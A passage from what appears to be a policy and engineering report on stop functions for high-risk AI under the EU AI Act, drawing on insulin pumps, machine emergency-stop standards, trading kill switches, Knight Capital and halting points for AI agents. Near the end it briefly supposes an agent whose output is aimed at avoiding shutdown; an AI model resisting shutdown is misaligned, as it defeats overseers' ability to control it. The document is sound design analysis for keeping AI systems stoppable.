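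A person with type 1 diabetes makes little or no insulin. With too little insulin, her blood sugar rises and, after some hours, her body may start to produce dangerous levels of acids called ketones. With too much, her blood sugar falls, and she can become confused, have a seizure or lose consciousness. Pumps normally deliver only fast-acting insulin, so she has no long-acting reserve when the pump stops, though the insulin she has already received keeps working for several hours.

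Suppose she needs 1 unit of insulin an hour between meals, each unit lowers her blood sugar by about 2 mmol/L, and her blood sugar is now a healthy 7 mmol/L. A faulty sensor gives a far higher reading, and the AI raises the dose to 3 units an hour. She notices and presses stop. The pump could then deliver nothing, hold the last rate, or return to a preset basal rate, the steady background dose her doctor programmed. The table gives the approximate eventual effect on her blood sugar of the insulin each option adds or withholds after the stop.

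| After the stop, the pump | In 30 minutes | In four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers nothing | Half a unit too little; blood sugar about 1 mmol/L higher | 4 units too little; about 8 mmol/L higher, and ketones may be building up |
| Holds the last rate of 3 units an hour | 1 unit too much; about 2 mmol/L lower | 8 units too much; enough for a 16 mmol/L fall, which is life-threatening |
| Returns to the preset 1 unit an hour | No change | No change, unless she eats, exercises or falls ill |

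These figures are illustrative. Patients differ widely in how much insulin they need and how strongly they respond to it, so a provider would need clinical data on its own device and on the full range of likely users, including small children.

Holding the last rate is the worst choice here. People press stop when they doubt the AI, and the last rate is the AI's most recent decision, so holding it is safe only if the AI was right. If the AI had been dosing correctly and had only lost its connection for a few minutes, holding the rate would disturb the patient least.

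Delivering no insulin, which looks like the natural meaning of "stop", is acceptable for half an hour in this example but harmful after four hours. It also fails if the sensor has the opposite fault and wrongly reports low blood sugar. The AI might already have cut off her insulin for hours, and a stop that delivers nothing would keep it off.

The preset rate does best in the table, but the table leaves out what the pump did before she pressed stop. If it had run at 3 units an hour for an hour, she has 2 surplus units in her body, enough to lower her blood sugar from 7 to about 3 mmol/L, which is too low. No stop function can remove that insulin, and returning to the preset rate at once leaves the whole surplus in place. Delivering nothing for two hours would withhold about 2 units and roughly balance the surplus. The pump should then return to the preset rate. She may still need to eat some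 sugar, because the surplus insulin acts before the pause in delivery takes effect. This fits the IEC draft, under which equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before the final one.

The preset rate does not cover meals, so she has to know that the AI has stopped and that she must work out those doses herself. If a stop switched the pump to its preset rate without telling her, she could eat lunch believing that the AI would handle the dose. The preset rate also relies on the pump's motor, battery and tubing. If the tubing is blocked, no setting on the pump is safe, so the safe state has to include an alarm and an insulin pen.

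### Choosing among several safe states

Under ISO 26262, a requirement to reach or maintain a safe state is written with a particular hazardous event in mind, and most systems face more than one. A car's electronics may need to respond differently to a fault at high speed than to one on a slope. Stopping an insulin pump is appropriate when a patient's blood sugar is falling but dangerous when it is already high.

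A designer can start from the hazardous events identified in the hazard analysis. For each event, she lists the states the system could enter and rejects any that it cannot reach in time, that depend on the failed part, or that it cannot maintain until help arrives. She then compares the risks that the other states leave for everyone affected. If one state is acceptable for every event, she should generally use it alone, because a single state is easier to build, test and explain. Otherwise, the system needs several states and a way to choose between them.

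The pump can choose correctly between delivering nothing and delivering the preset rate only if it has a reliable reading of the patient's blood sugar, and in the example its sensor has failed. The overseer could choose instead, but that would require two or three buttons, and a frightened patient would have to diagnose the fault before she could stop the pump. A finger-prick test would help if she has time to take one. Without reliable information, the designer needs a default that does tolerable harm under every foreseeable fault. For this pump, that is probably the preset rate with a loud alarm, and the pump should deliver nothing only when a separate measurement confirms low blood sugar.

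The 1997 draft of IEC 61508 left out the concept of "fail safe", on the ground that it suits fairly simple systems that fail in well-understood ways. The 2010 edition accepts fail-safe principles if a design meets the standard's other requirements. But the original concern applies strongly to a model that has learned its behaviour from data, because nobody can list all the ways it may go wrong. This is a reason to favour safe states that do not depend on how the model failed. For example, a basal rate that a doctor set last month is the same whether the AI was giving too much insulin, too little or erratic amounts.

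## What do emergency-stop rules for machines teach?

The insulin pump's preset rate protects the patient only if her stop button reliably switches the pump to that rate. Machine builders have detailed rules for such buttons. These are the main stop rules for AI safety components in machines until the Commission's delegated act applies, but they do not bind the provider of a CV-sorting system.

The international standard for emergency-stop buttons is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), now in its third edition. It defines an emergency stop as a function that a person starts with a single action to avert or reduce hazards to people, or damage to the machine or the work in progress. It covers all machines except hand-held ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

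### What happens after somebody presses the button

Suppose a man's sleeve catches in a lathe, a machine that spins metal against a cutting tool. A colleague hits the red button on the front.

A single action triggers the stop, so the operator doesn't have to open a menu or ask permission. ISO also requires a design that lets the operator press the button without first considering what the stop will do. The designer has to work out the consequences beforehand because the operator won't have time.

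Her command overrides every other function, whether the lathe is in automatic production or in a slow set-up mode. It must not disable other protection, such as a mechanism for freeing trapped people or putting out a fire. Some equipment may therefore have to stay on. ISO gives the example of magnetic chucks, which hold the workpiece in place. If the stop switched off the magnet while the lathe was still turning, the workpiece could fly off.

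The lathe must then stop its dangerous movements without creating new hazards and without any further action from her, so that she can turn to the man. The button stays in, and while it does, no start command, even from another panel, has any effect on the movements it stopped.

To run the lathe again, somebody must deliberately release the button and then give a separate start command. According to *Safety of machinery*, a publisher's summary from iTeh Standards, the 2006 edition of the standard allowed a reset only at the place where the stop was triggered. A person standing there can see whether the man is clear of the lathe.

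ISO calls the emergency stop a complementary measure, which manufacturers may not use in place of guards and other safeguards. Leuze, a sensor manufacturer, ranks it below technical safeguards and design changes because a person has to trigger it. The button helps after a sleeve has caught in the machine, whereas a guard would have kept the sleeve out. An AI provider that uses the stop function to excuse a poorly tested model makes the mistake this rule is meant to prevent.

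The button also does not protect a technician who later climbs into the lathe to change a bearing. ISO notes that an emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up. A colleague might release the button and start the lathe without seeing him, so he needs to isolate the machine from its power supply.

For ISO, an emergency can arise from a breakdown or during normal operation, for instance because of something a person does. This fits the CV sorter, which the recruiter may need to stop even though nothing in it has broken.

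### How reliable the button has to be

An emergency stop can fail months before anyone needs it, for example because a wire has come loose behind the panel. ISO therefore treats the whole chain as emergency stop equipment, from the button through the control logic to the parts that cut the power or apply the brake. ISO 13850 refers to the standards ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, which engineers use to grade how often a safety function fails dangerously, meaning it would not work when needed.

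Machine builders usually give the minimum for an emergency stop as performance level c on the ISO scale, though a manufacturer should check that figure in the full text of ISO 13850 before relying on it. Level c corresponds to between one and three dangerous failures per million hours. On a machine that runs day and night, the emergency stop would fail dangerously about once in 38 to 114 years. A thousand such machines would have between 9 and 26 of these failures a year, and without regular tests some would be discovered only in an emergency.

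Article 14 of the AI Act sets no comparable figure for any system, whether a surgical robot or recruitment software.

### Three ways to stop a motor

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. *Stop Categories*, from a manual by the robot maker Universal Robots, describes them as follows.

- In category 0, the machine cuts the power at once.
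- In category 1, it uses its power to come to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- In category 2, it comes to a controlled stop and keeps the power on.

Only categories 0 and 1 can serve as emergency stops. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 when there is danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode. After a category 2 stop, the motor still has power and only the control electronics hold it still. If they are faulty, they could move it again while somebody has a hand inside the machine.

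Cutting a machine's power at once can be more dangerous than using the power to brake it. Suppose the heavy spindle of a machine tool, its rotating shaft, turns 50 times a second. If the power is cut and there is no brake, the spindle coasts for 60 seconds. If the power stays on, the drive, the electronics that control the motor, can stop it in 3 seconds. Assuming it slows evenly in both cases, the spindle makes about 1,500 more turns when it coasts and 75 when the drive brakes it, so cutting the power is much more dangerous for a worker whose sleeve has caught.

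The controlled stop depends on a working drive. The table shows how long the spindle takes to stop in four designs, first with a working drive and then with one that does not respond to the stop command and keeps the spindle at full speed. In the category 1 design, a separate timer cuts the power after 4 seconds whatever the drive is doing.

| Design | Drive works | Drive ignores the command |
|---|---|---|
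| Category 0, no brake | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Category 0, with a mechanical brake that closes when the power goes | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Category 1, power cut after 4 seconds | 3 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Category 2 | 3 seconds | Does not stop |

The mechanical brake has the shortest worst-case stopping time, and the 2006 edition allowed for braking in category 0. But a brake adds cost, wears out, and may stop the spindle so abruptly that the workpiece comes loose. A designer could also add the brake to the category 1 design, which would then stop in 3 seconds with a working drive and about 9 with a faulty one.

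If the timer cut the power after 2 seconds, the spindle would still be turning at a third of its full speed and would coast for another 20 seconds. The designer has to make the delay long enough to stop the heaviest workpiece the machine can hold.

After a risk assessment, a manufacturer may choose a category 0 emergency stop, which cuts the power immediately, and should do so if that alone stops the machine quickly. Control Design's trade article *how machines stop in emergency situations* is too narrow because it treats the emergency stop as a category 1 stop. A manufacturer that chooses category 0 still has to consider gravity. Leuze warns that a vertical axis without a brake can drop after somebody has safely shut off the compressed air.

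A category 1 stop is harder to justify on a machine whose movement is controlled by AI, because if the AI also does the braking, the stop depends on a system the worker has just decided not to trust. A simpler controller that does not use the model's output would avoid this problem, as the insulin pump's preset rate does.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

Manufacturers can choose whether to follow ISO and IEC standards, but they must follow the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which has its stop rules in Annex III.

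Every machine needs a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and each workstation needs one that stops some or all of the machine's functions, depending on the hazards. Once the machine has stopped, it must cut the energy to its actuators, the motors and cylinders that move it. If production requires the power to stay on, the machine must monitor and maintain the standstill, which is the legal counterpart of a category 2 stop.

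Machines also need one or more emergency stop devices, which must stop the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". For the spindle, this favours braking over coasting. Much of the rest matches ISO 13850, including the requirements that the device latch, that it be released deliberately, that restarting be a separate step, and that the device serve only as a back-up to other protection.

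Other clauses protect the stop command. Once somebody has given it, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping, not even a power failure or a lost network connection. If a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. A worker at the far end of a production line can therefore stop it even while somebody else is operating it.

#### When a machine can do without the device

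A manufacturer may leave out the emergency stop device if it would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not enable the special measures the risk requires. Hand-held and hand-guided machines are also exempt. All of these machines must still have an ordinary stop control.

The exemption is easier to test than "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14, because a manufacturer can measure the stopping time with and without the device. AI providers could similarly ask whether a stop control would get the system to its safe state sooner than the overseer already can. It would for the CV sorter but not for the credit scorer, where closing the window is just as quick. The test also leaves out performance, so a manufacturer cannot omit the button on the grounds that workers might press it too often and slow down production. That reasoning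 is close to the argument that the AI Act's negotiators dropped from point (e).

#### Linked machines

If machines work together, their stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment that may be dangerous if it keeps running. For example, stopping a press may not protect workers if a conveyor keeps feeding it steel sheets.

ISO uses the term "span of control" for the section of machinery that a particular button stops. According to iTeh Standards, the span can be part of a machine, the whole machine or a group of machines. A wide span makes the button more likely to stop the right machinery, but pressing it also interrupts more work, which may make people slower to press it.

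#### The supervisor of a driverless machine

The Machinery Regulation's closest equivalent to the AI Act's overseer is the "supervisor" of autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless warehouse truck. The supervisor watches the truck remotely, though not continuously, and the supervisor's controls may only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The truck must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations, and it must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive. Article 14 of the AI Act does not make operation depend on active oversight in this way, so a CV sorter may keep running when its overseer is off duty.

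One clause allows the supervisor's actions, apparently including the stop, only when she can see the truck and its working area, directly or indirectly, and the truck's protective devices are working. Read literally, it means that a supervisor whose camera fails would not be allowed to stop the truck when she may most want to. The condition makes sense for starting and moving the truck but not for stopping it.

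A manufacturer can avoid the problem by making the truck stop itself when the camera fails. That would fit the neighbouring rules, which require the truck's control system to perform its safety functions by itself even while following the supervisor's orders. Remote-controlled machines must also stop automatically if the driver loses control, if they detect a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a set time, as when the radio link breaks.

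The stop rules, including the one on emergency stop devices, do not apply to a machine's travelling function. A forklift truck's forks need an emergency stop, but separate braking rules cover its wheels. These require a main brake control for the driver and, where safety requires it, an independent emergency one. The rules probably differ because cutting the power to a vehicle on a ramp may not stop it.

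### What the delegated act may add

The Commission does not appear to have published a draft of its AI rules for machinery. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation complains that nobody yet knows precisely how the new rules will reflect each of the Act's requirements. It wants a timetable and a role for unions and safety experts.

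The unions also claim that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the Act's. That is fair for data governance, bias and quality management, but overstated for control. Annex III already bars machines with "self-evolving behaviour" from acting beyond their defined task and movement space, and requires that it be possible to correct them at all times to keep them safe. The emergency-stop rules are also more precise than point (e).

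The unions' own example is a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time to avoid hitting the colleague. A stop function for the AI would not have helped, because the danger came from the AI failing to brake. Afterwards, a record of why the AI failed would be more useful than a stop button.

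The forklift also shows why the Commission should not copy point (e) word for word. Under the Act, the "system" that must come to a halt is the AI system, which in a machine may be the component that protects people. Halting a camera system that detects hands near a blade makes the machine more dangerous if the blade keeps turning. The Machinery Regulation already requires protective devices to remain fully effective or give a stop command. A good delegated act would connect this rule to point (e), so that a machine stops or switches to another safeguard whenever somebody halts its safety AI. The Commission will also have to decide whether an overseer's power to stop should cover travel, which the present stop rules leave out.

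EUROGIP reports that, until the delegated act applies, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the matching machinery requirements. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), lawyers writing about the provisional deal, advise manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime and to consider the state of science and technology, to avoid liability. The unions object that a standard can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one. They are right, but their objection matters less for stopping because that legal duty already exists.

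### Which principles carry over to AI

The table lists the main principles of machine stops and shows whether they suit an AI system that is not part of a machine, such as the CV sorter.

| Machine principle | Carries over? | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| One human action is enough | Directly | One click, for an overseer who is already logged in |
| Available at all times and in every mode | Directly | The control works even if the model hangs, and at night if the system runs at night |
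| Overrides other functions | Directly | The stop takes priority over scheduled and queued tasks |
| Leaves other protection working | Directly | Logs, backups and independent checks stay on |
| Stays stopped until a person resets it | Directly | No scheduler or server can restart the system by itself |
| Reset does not restart | Directly | Releasing the stop and starting the system are separate steps |
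| Back-up to other protection | Directly | The stop does not excuse weak testing or poor data |
| Reset only at the place of the stop | With changes | The person who resets needs to see why the overseer pressed stop |
| No need to weigh the effects before pressing | With changes | True only if the provider has found a state that is safe whenever somebody presses |
| Minimum reliability | With changes | Hardware failure rates suit the button and its wiring; software faults need other evidence |
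| Stop categories | With changes | The choice is between ending tasks at once and completing them first |
| Stops linked equipment | With changes | Reaches only software that the provider controls or can command by contract |
| No device where it would not lessen the risk | With changes | A useful test of "appropriate and proportionate", though the Act does not prescribe it |
| Anyone within reach can press | Not at all | The people at risk are usually somewhere else |
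| The danger ends when the movement ends | Not at all | Decisions already made keep their effects |

The latch is easy to overlook in software. Many servers automatically restart any program that ends unexpectedly, because they treat this as a crash. If the recruiter's stop button only ended the sorter's program, the sorter could be running again within seconds, so the provider has to store the stop command somewhere that the program checks before it starts.

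Letting one action stop the system makes mistakes and abuse easier. Machine builders can fit a shroud around the button to prevent accidental presses, and a remote-controlled machine must respond only to its intended control units. An AI provider can similarly accept commands only from logged-in overseers. It can be stricter about restarting than stopping, because a mistaken restart of the sorter could send out hundreds of wrongful rejections, while a mistaken stop would cause an hour's delay. The provider might therefore let any recruiter stop the sorter but require a second person's approval to restart it.

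### Where the comparison breaks down

Perez sorts stops into four types. An escalator has a visible hazard and a button that anyone may press. A process plant needs a sequenced shutdown, stopping a railway affects a whole network, and with AI agents, several parties share control of the activity. The emergency-stop button belongs to the escalator type, where the danger is typically visible, close to the button, and over once the movement ends. The danger from the CV sorter is hard to see, arises away from the button, and can continue after the system stops.

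Anyone near the lathe can see a caught sleeve, but a fault in the sorter can be harder to see. Suppose the sorter receives 400 applications in a day, 80 of them from people with a gap in their work history, and rejects 76 of those 80 and 128 of the other 320. The recruiter who reads through the 204 rejections finds that 37% come from people with a gap, and each rejection may look reasonable by itself. She sees the fault only if somebody compares the rejection rates, which are 95% for people with a gap and 40% for everyone else.

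A provider can narrow this difference by displaying the comparison and raising an alert. Machine manufacturers already have similar duties. Operators must be able to read the necessary indicators from the control position, and a driverless truck must alert its supervisor to danger. But an alert covers only the comparisons someone thought to make. If the sorter started rejecting people from one postcode, a display about career gaps would not show it.

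The distance between the stop button and the people at risk is harder to overcome. The Machinery Regulation generally keeps controls out of danger zones but makes an exception for emergency stops, so that a person in danger may be able to reach one. Job applicants rejected by an AI system have no stop button, and giving them one would let any disappointed candidate halt recruitment for everyone. They have to complain to the employer and rely on the recruiter to act, so how well the stop function protects them depends on how well the complaints procedure works.

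Stopping a lathe ends the danger, but this is not true of every machine. Under the Machinery Regulation, an operator must be able to stop a pesticide sprayer immediately, and the sprayer must not leak while it is stopped. Pesticide already on the field stays there, however, and it may be invisible and may spread with the rain. The old rules fit an AI-controlled robot arm well, because the arm can't hit anyone once it is still. For a provider, whether the danger ends when the product stops matters more than whether the product is a machine or software.

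Perez's incident data suggest a similar division. Two language models coded about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, of which he kept 1,213, and found no stop in roughly 80%. Where a stop had been possible, cases involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked something legal or institutional, such as the authority to stop the system. The 80% probably overstates the problem, since a stop that comes early enough prevents the harm and leaves no incident to report. The difference between the kinds of harm is more informative, though it also depends on how well the models judged what was missing. It implies that a better button would help more with the robot arm than with the CV sorter, where somebody also needs the authority and the evidence to press it.

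When the danger continues after the system stops, the provider also has to help people undo what the system did. If the sorter's fault began at 9:05 and the recruiter stopped it at 11:30, the 10:00 and 11:00 batches have already gone out. She needs a list of everyone rejected in them so that she can write to those applicants before they accept other jobs. Emergency-stop rules don't require a list like this because a stopped lathe leaves no decisions to reverse.

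## How can software that makes decisions or acts online be halted safely?

The recruiter can write to wrongly rejected applicants only if their details survive the stop. Suppose she has no pause control, and the IT department ends the sorter's program at 11:30. The rejections from 10:00 and 11:00 are already in applicants' inboxes. The noon batch is waiting in the mail server, a separate program that will still send it on time. The sorter was halfway through one applicant's record, so the database lists that applicant as rejected but gives no reason. At midnight a scheduled job will delete the CVs of everyone rejected that day. Another 300 applicants are waiting for an answer, but the sorter had not yet opened their CVs and nobody is handling their applications.

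The sorter has stopped, but hardly in a safe state. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem. Punzi, Tramacere and their colleagues, who are academics and bank staff, turned Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and its annex on technical documentation into 488 questions for companies that build recruitment software on somebody else's language model. One of the questions on point (e) requires the provider to explain how it handles "previously processed instances" when a malfunction halts the system.

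### The halting procedure

None of the forty instruments Perez surveyed specifies the order of steps in a stop. The following sequence applies general software practice to the sorter.

1. Close intake. The sorter takes no new cases. The online application form can stay open if it stores applications for later, so that nobody misses a deadline because of the halt.
2. Finish or abort work in progress. The sorter either completes the record it is writing or returns the case to the untouched pile.
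3. Hold back outputs that have not yet taken effect. The mail server keeps the noon batch. It needs its own command to do so, because those emails have already left the sorter.
4. Cancel scheduled jobs. These include the sorter's next hourly run and any job in another program that relies on its results, such as the midnight deletion.
5. Withdraw credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let the sorter use other systems. If a forgotten copy is still running on a test server, it can no longer reach the mail server.
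6. Preserve logs and state. The logs record what the sorter did. The state includes its settings, its queues and the version of the model it was using.
7. Pass open cases to the fallback, here the recruiters, with a list showing how far each case got.
8. Control the restart. The sorter stays off until somebody has dealt with the fault and decided what to do with the emails it held back.

One press should start the whole sequence. The recruiter needs the first three steps completed within seconds, but the handover to her colleagues may take the rest of the day.

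Whether to finish or abort a task depends on what remains to be done. If the model has already scored an applicant and the software only has to save the reason, finishing takes a few milliseconds and leaves a complete record. If the model hasn't produced the score yet, the software should abort, because the recruiter has just stopped trusting the scores. Either way, the provider should set a time limit, like the timer that cuts the power in a category 1 stop, so that a task that hangs can't keep the sorter running indefinitely.

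When the software is doing serious harm, the provider may need to change the order of the shutdown steps. Withdrawing its credentials first stops it from reaching other systems, but can leave half-written records that it no longer has permission to repair. Withdrawing them late leaves a faulty system with full access while it cleans up. A provider can avoid much of this conflict by having a small conventional program do the cleanup, with its own credentials and without using the model. The stop then cuts off the model's part of the system at once, and the small program completes or cancels any unfinished operations.

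Stopping a system can destroy its logs, because many companies rent servers that erase their temporary storage at shutdown. Perez also warns that cutting the power may destroy or corrupt the records needed to reconstruct events. Punzi and colleagues list what a useful log entry might contain, including the input, the model version, the processing steps, the time, and the user or service that requested the decision. They also ask how the provider can show that nobody altered the evidence before it notified the authorities. Few laws on stopping AI address how to preserve this evidence. Perez mentions a Chinese regulation on human-like AI services, under which a provider that stops its service over a major security threat must store the records, and a bill in the US Congress that would require companies to preserve the model and its operating data.

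The greatest risk at restart is that the software picks up where it left off. If the mail server releases the noon batch as soon as the sorter comes back, the recruiter has only delayed the wrongful rejections. Held outputs should stay held by default until a person has checked them or the repaired system has produced new ones.

### Rollback, compensating actions and checkpoints

A rollback returns data to an earlier state. Databases do this routinely by grouping related changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the sorter had saved the rejection and the reason in one transaction, stopping its program halfway through would have left neither in the database, and the applicant would still count as unprocessed.

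A transaction normally covers only one database, so undoing it cannot recall an email from an inbox or money from a bank account. For these the provider needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one as far as possible, such as a correction letter or a refund. Compensation is rarely complete. For example, an applicant who was wrongly rejected may have accepted another job before the correction letter arrives.

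A compensating action can also fail or do harm. If the software that wrongly rejected people also writes the correction letters, it may address them to the wrong people. A person should approve the list of recipients, and someone has to follow up on undelivered letters.

A checkpoint is a saved record of progress that lets software resume without starting again. Suppose a program saves one after every 100 cases and stops after case 550. It resumes from case 500 and repeats 50 cases. This is harmless if the results are still drafts, but if the program sends each decision immediately, 50 people get a second letter and perhaps a second payment. The usual protection is to give every action a unique number, so that the bank or mail server can detect and ignore repeats.

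The choice of checkpoint depends on when the fault began. If it began at case 180, the checkpoint at case 500 includes 320 cases processed after the fault, some or all of them wrongly, so the provider has to return to the checkpoint at case 100. Providers often learn when a fault began only after days of investigation, so they should keep old checkpoints for longer than they expect to need them.

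### A benefits system stopped halfway

Suppose a city uses AI to decide applications for housing benefit, a use that Annex III also covers. An official notices that the system has been counting one-off payments, such as tax refunds, as monthly income, so it has refused people who qualify. When she presses stop, the system has decided 550 of that day's 1,000 applications.

| Applications | Condition at the halt | What a safe state requires |
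|---|---|---|
| 400 | Decision sent | Keep awards in payment, review refusals first, tell the people affected, protect their right to appeal |
| 150 | Decision made but not sent | Hold the decisions and mark them as suspended wherever other systems can read them |
| 450 | Untouched | Keep each applicant's place and date, and have officials decide within the legal deadline |

#### The 400 decisions already sent

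Assume that 280 of the 400 letters are awards and 120 are refusals. The city should keep paying the 280 households while it checks the amounts, because this fault could only have made their awards too small. If a different fault has made some awards too large, the city can try to recover the excess later, whereas a family that misses its rent may lose its home. Emailing all 400 people to tell them to ignore the letter would be the quickest response, but it would leave the 280 households unsure whether they can pay the rent.

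The 120 refusals are urgent because time limits for appeals may be running from the date of the letters. The city should tell the people refused that it is reviewing their cases, and extend the time limits where national law allows. It may also have to issue a formal new decision to replace each wrong one. The rules on withdrawing a decision differ between countries, and often make it harder to withdraw an award than a refusal.

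The city needs to check the number 400. Suppose the mail server confirms only 396 letters, and the records do not show what happened to the other four. The city should treat these as sent when it decides whom to contact, since a needless apology does little harm. If four payments were unconfirmed, it should ask the bank whether they went through before paying again.

#### The 150 decisions not yet sent

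These 150 decisions can take effect even if the official keeps the letters from going out. If the payments office reads the same database, it may already have scheduled the awards. If the city's school-meals service reads it too, a child may lose free lunches because of a refusal her parents have never seen. The system therefore has to mark all 150 as suspended in the database itself, and the other programs have to recognise that mark.

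The city should keep them, because they are evidence of the fault and many are probably correct. An official can check each one and adopt or replace it.

In AESIA's social-aid example, where an official approves every amount, the 150 would be proposals with no legal effect, which makes the halt much simpler. The 400 would still need review, because the officials who approved them may have overlooked the fault. AESIA recommends recording the system's proposal and the official's final decision. If the officials accepted all 400 proposals unchanged, the city should not take this as evidence that the proposals were right.

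#### The 450 untouched applications

The system has made no mistakes in these cases, but the applicants are waiting for money, and how long they wait depends on the fallback. If the city has six officials who can each decide 15 applications a day, together they can decide 90. Checking an existing decision takes half as long, so the 450 new decisions and 550 checks are as much work as 725 decisions, which would take about eight working days. But 40 new applications also arrive each day, leaving capacity for only 50 decisions a day from the backlog, so clearing it takes about 15 working days.

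The order in which officials check the decisions matters a great deal to the people affected, and checking the 120 refusals first takes less than a day. Good logs can also reduce the work. If they show that only 90 of the 550 decisions involved a one-off payment, the officials have 90 decisions to check, and the backlog takes about ten working days. Checking only those 90 is safe only if the one-off payments were the only fault, so the officials should also check a random sample of the others.

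A city without six spare officials cannot fall back on handling applications by hand, even if its continuity plan includes that option. Before buying the system, it should find out how many applications its staff can handle this way.

### When the cases compete with each other

Each benefit application can largely be decided on its own, but job applicants compete with one another. Punzi and colleagues describe a typical recruitment system that extracts information from each CV, converts it into numbers, scores the applicant against the job, and ranks applicants by score to produce a shortlist. A recruiter then chooses from the shortlist.

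Suppose the sorter halts after scoring 120 of 200 applicants. If the recruiter draws a shortlist of ten from those 120, the other 80 lose their chance because of their place in the queue. A safe state here means that nobody issues a shortlist until all 200 have been treated the same way, even though some of the 120 scores may be sound.

The same applies after a restart. If the provider repairs the fault by changing the model, the old and new scores are no longer comparable, and the sorter has to score all 200 again. A provider that uses another company's model may not be able to reproduce the old scores, because that company can update or retire the model. Punzi and colleagues ask providers whether they have planned for such updates and outages. So a provider planning for a halt should save the scores and inputs, rather than rely on running the old model again if an applicant asks why she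 was rejected.

### Kill functionality in financial trading

The closest EU precedent for a software stop is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which sets organisational requirements for investment firms that use algorithms to trade. Trading is not an Annex III use, so the regulation is only an analogy for Article 14.

An order is an offer to buy or sell, for instance 1,000 shares at €20 each. The firm can withdraw it until somebody accepts. After that, the firm owns the shares if it was buying, or owes them if it was selling.

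Article 12, headed *Kill functionality* in the version kept in British law, covers only orders that nobody has accepted yet. A firm must be able to cancel any or all of them immediately, as an emergency measure, at every trading venue to which it is connected, including orders from individual traders, trading desks and, where applicable, clients. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

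This is more precise than point (e) because it specifies what the firm must cancel, how fast and where. The duty to trace each order is especially useful, because a firm that knows which algorithm sent which order can stop the faulty one and leave the others trading. A benefits office would gain in the same way from being able to identify every decision made by one version of its model. The text does not mention a button. A firm asked ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, whether one button must cancel everything. ESMA's published reply, *Kill functionality* (2017), describes the duty as the ability to cancel outstanding orders at once.

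On its own, though, Article 12 covers only step 3 of the halting procedure. If a firm cancels its orders but leaves the algorithm running, the algorithm will soon place new ones.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires trading venues, which receive the orders, to operate their own kill functionality. Venues use it when a member cannot delete its own orders for technical reasons and asks the venue to do so, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the operator or an authority has ordered a suspension. A separate clause allows venues to cancel or revoke completed transactions if certain of their own systems malfunction. That clause does not cover a faulty algorithm at a trading firm, although other rules may help the firm.

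Providers of other high-risk software could copy the arrangement. The benefits office could arrange for its bank to hold everything the system sends on request, and the employer could arrange the same with its mail provider. That would work even if the system no longer responded.

#### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 a software fault at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, caused a loss usually put at $440 million to $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm is the fullest public account and the place to check exact figures.

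Knight had installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had old code, which the new system's signals accidentally reactivated. The old code did not register that customers' orders had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded roughly 400 million shares and built up unwanted positions worth several billion dollars.

Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have saved Knight, because the market had accepted the harmful orders almost as fast as the server sent them. Stopping the server earlier would have helped, since the loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. Even once the server stopped, Knight still held the shares. It could sell quickly and drive the price down, or sell slowly and risk the price falling anyway. Unwinding completed trades is slow, costly and incomplete, and Perez makes the same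 point about an AI agent that liquidates its owner's investments before she can read the confirmations.

While looking for the cause, Knight's engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old code then started up on those servers as well, and the losses grew faster. A provider that plans to return to an earlier version after a halt should test that version against current data and the current versions of connected systems, and should keep the system stopped while making the change.

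### Where an agent can be halted

The provider of the CV sorter usually knows which program to stop, but an agent's work is spread over several programs, often run by different companies. Suppose an employer replaces the sorter with a recruitment agent that searches a job site for candidates, emails them from the company's account and books interviews in the company's calendar.

The language model at the centre of the agent only produces text. To send an email, it writes a request, and an orchestrating program carries out the request through an account it has permission to use. Perez points out that people can impose a halt at the orchestrating program because it is conventional software. Somebody can revoke the program's credentials, close its account or cut its connection whatever the model writes, even if the model's output is aimed at avoiding a shutdown, provided that the agent cannot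 access those controls.

The table groups together some of Perez's six places to halt an agent and adds credentials as a separate entry.

| Where the halt applies | Who usually controls it | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that runs the model | New instructions from the model | The orchestrating program carries out instructions it already has, or switches to a backup model |
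| Orchestrating program | The employer, or the cloud company that hosts the program | New steps in the task | Jobs already passed to other services; other copies of the program |
| Credentials | The employer's IT staff, or the service that issued them | Access to the accounts concerned | Sessions that are already open; access through other accounts |
| Tools, such as email and the job site | The employer, or the company that runs the tool | That way of acting | The program retries later or uses a different tool |
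| Infrastructure: servers, processors, electricity | Cloud company, data centre, chip maker or utility | Everything on that equipment, including other customers' work | Copies on other equipment; messages and bookings already made |

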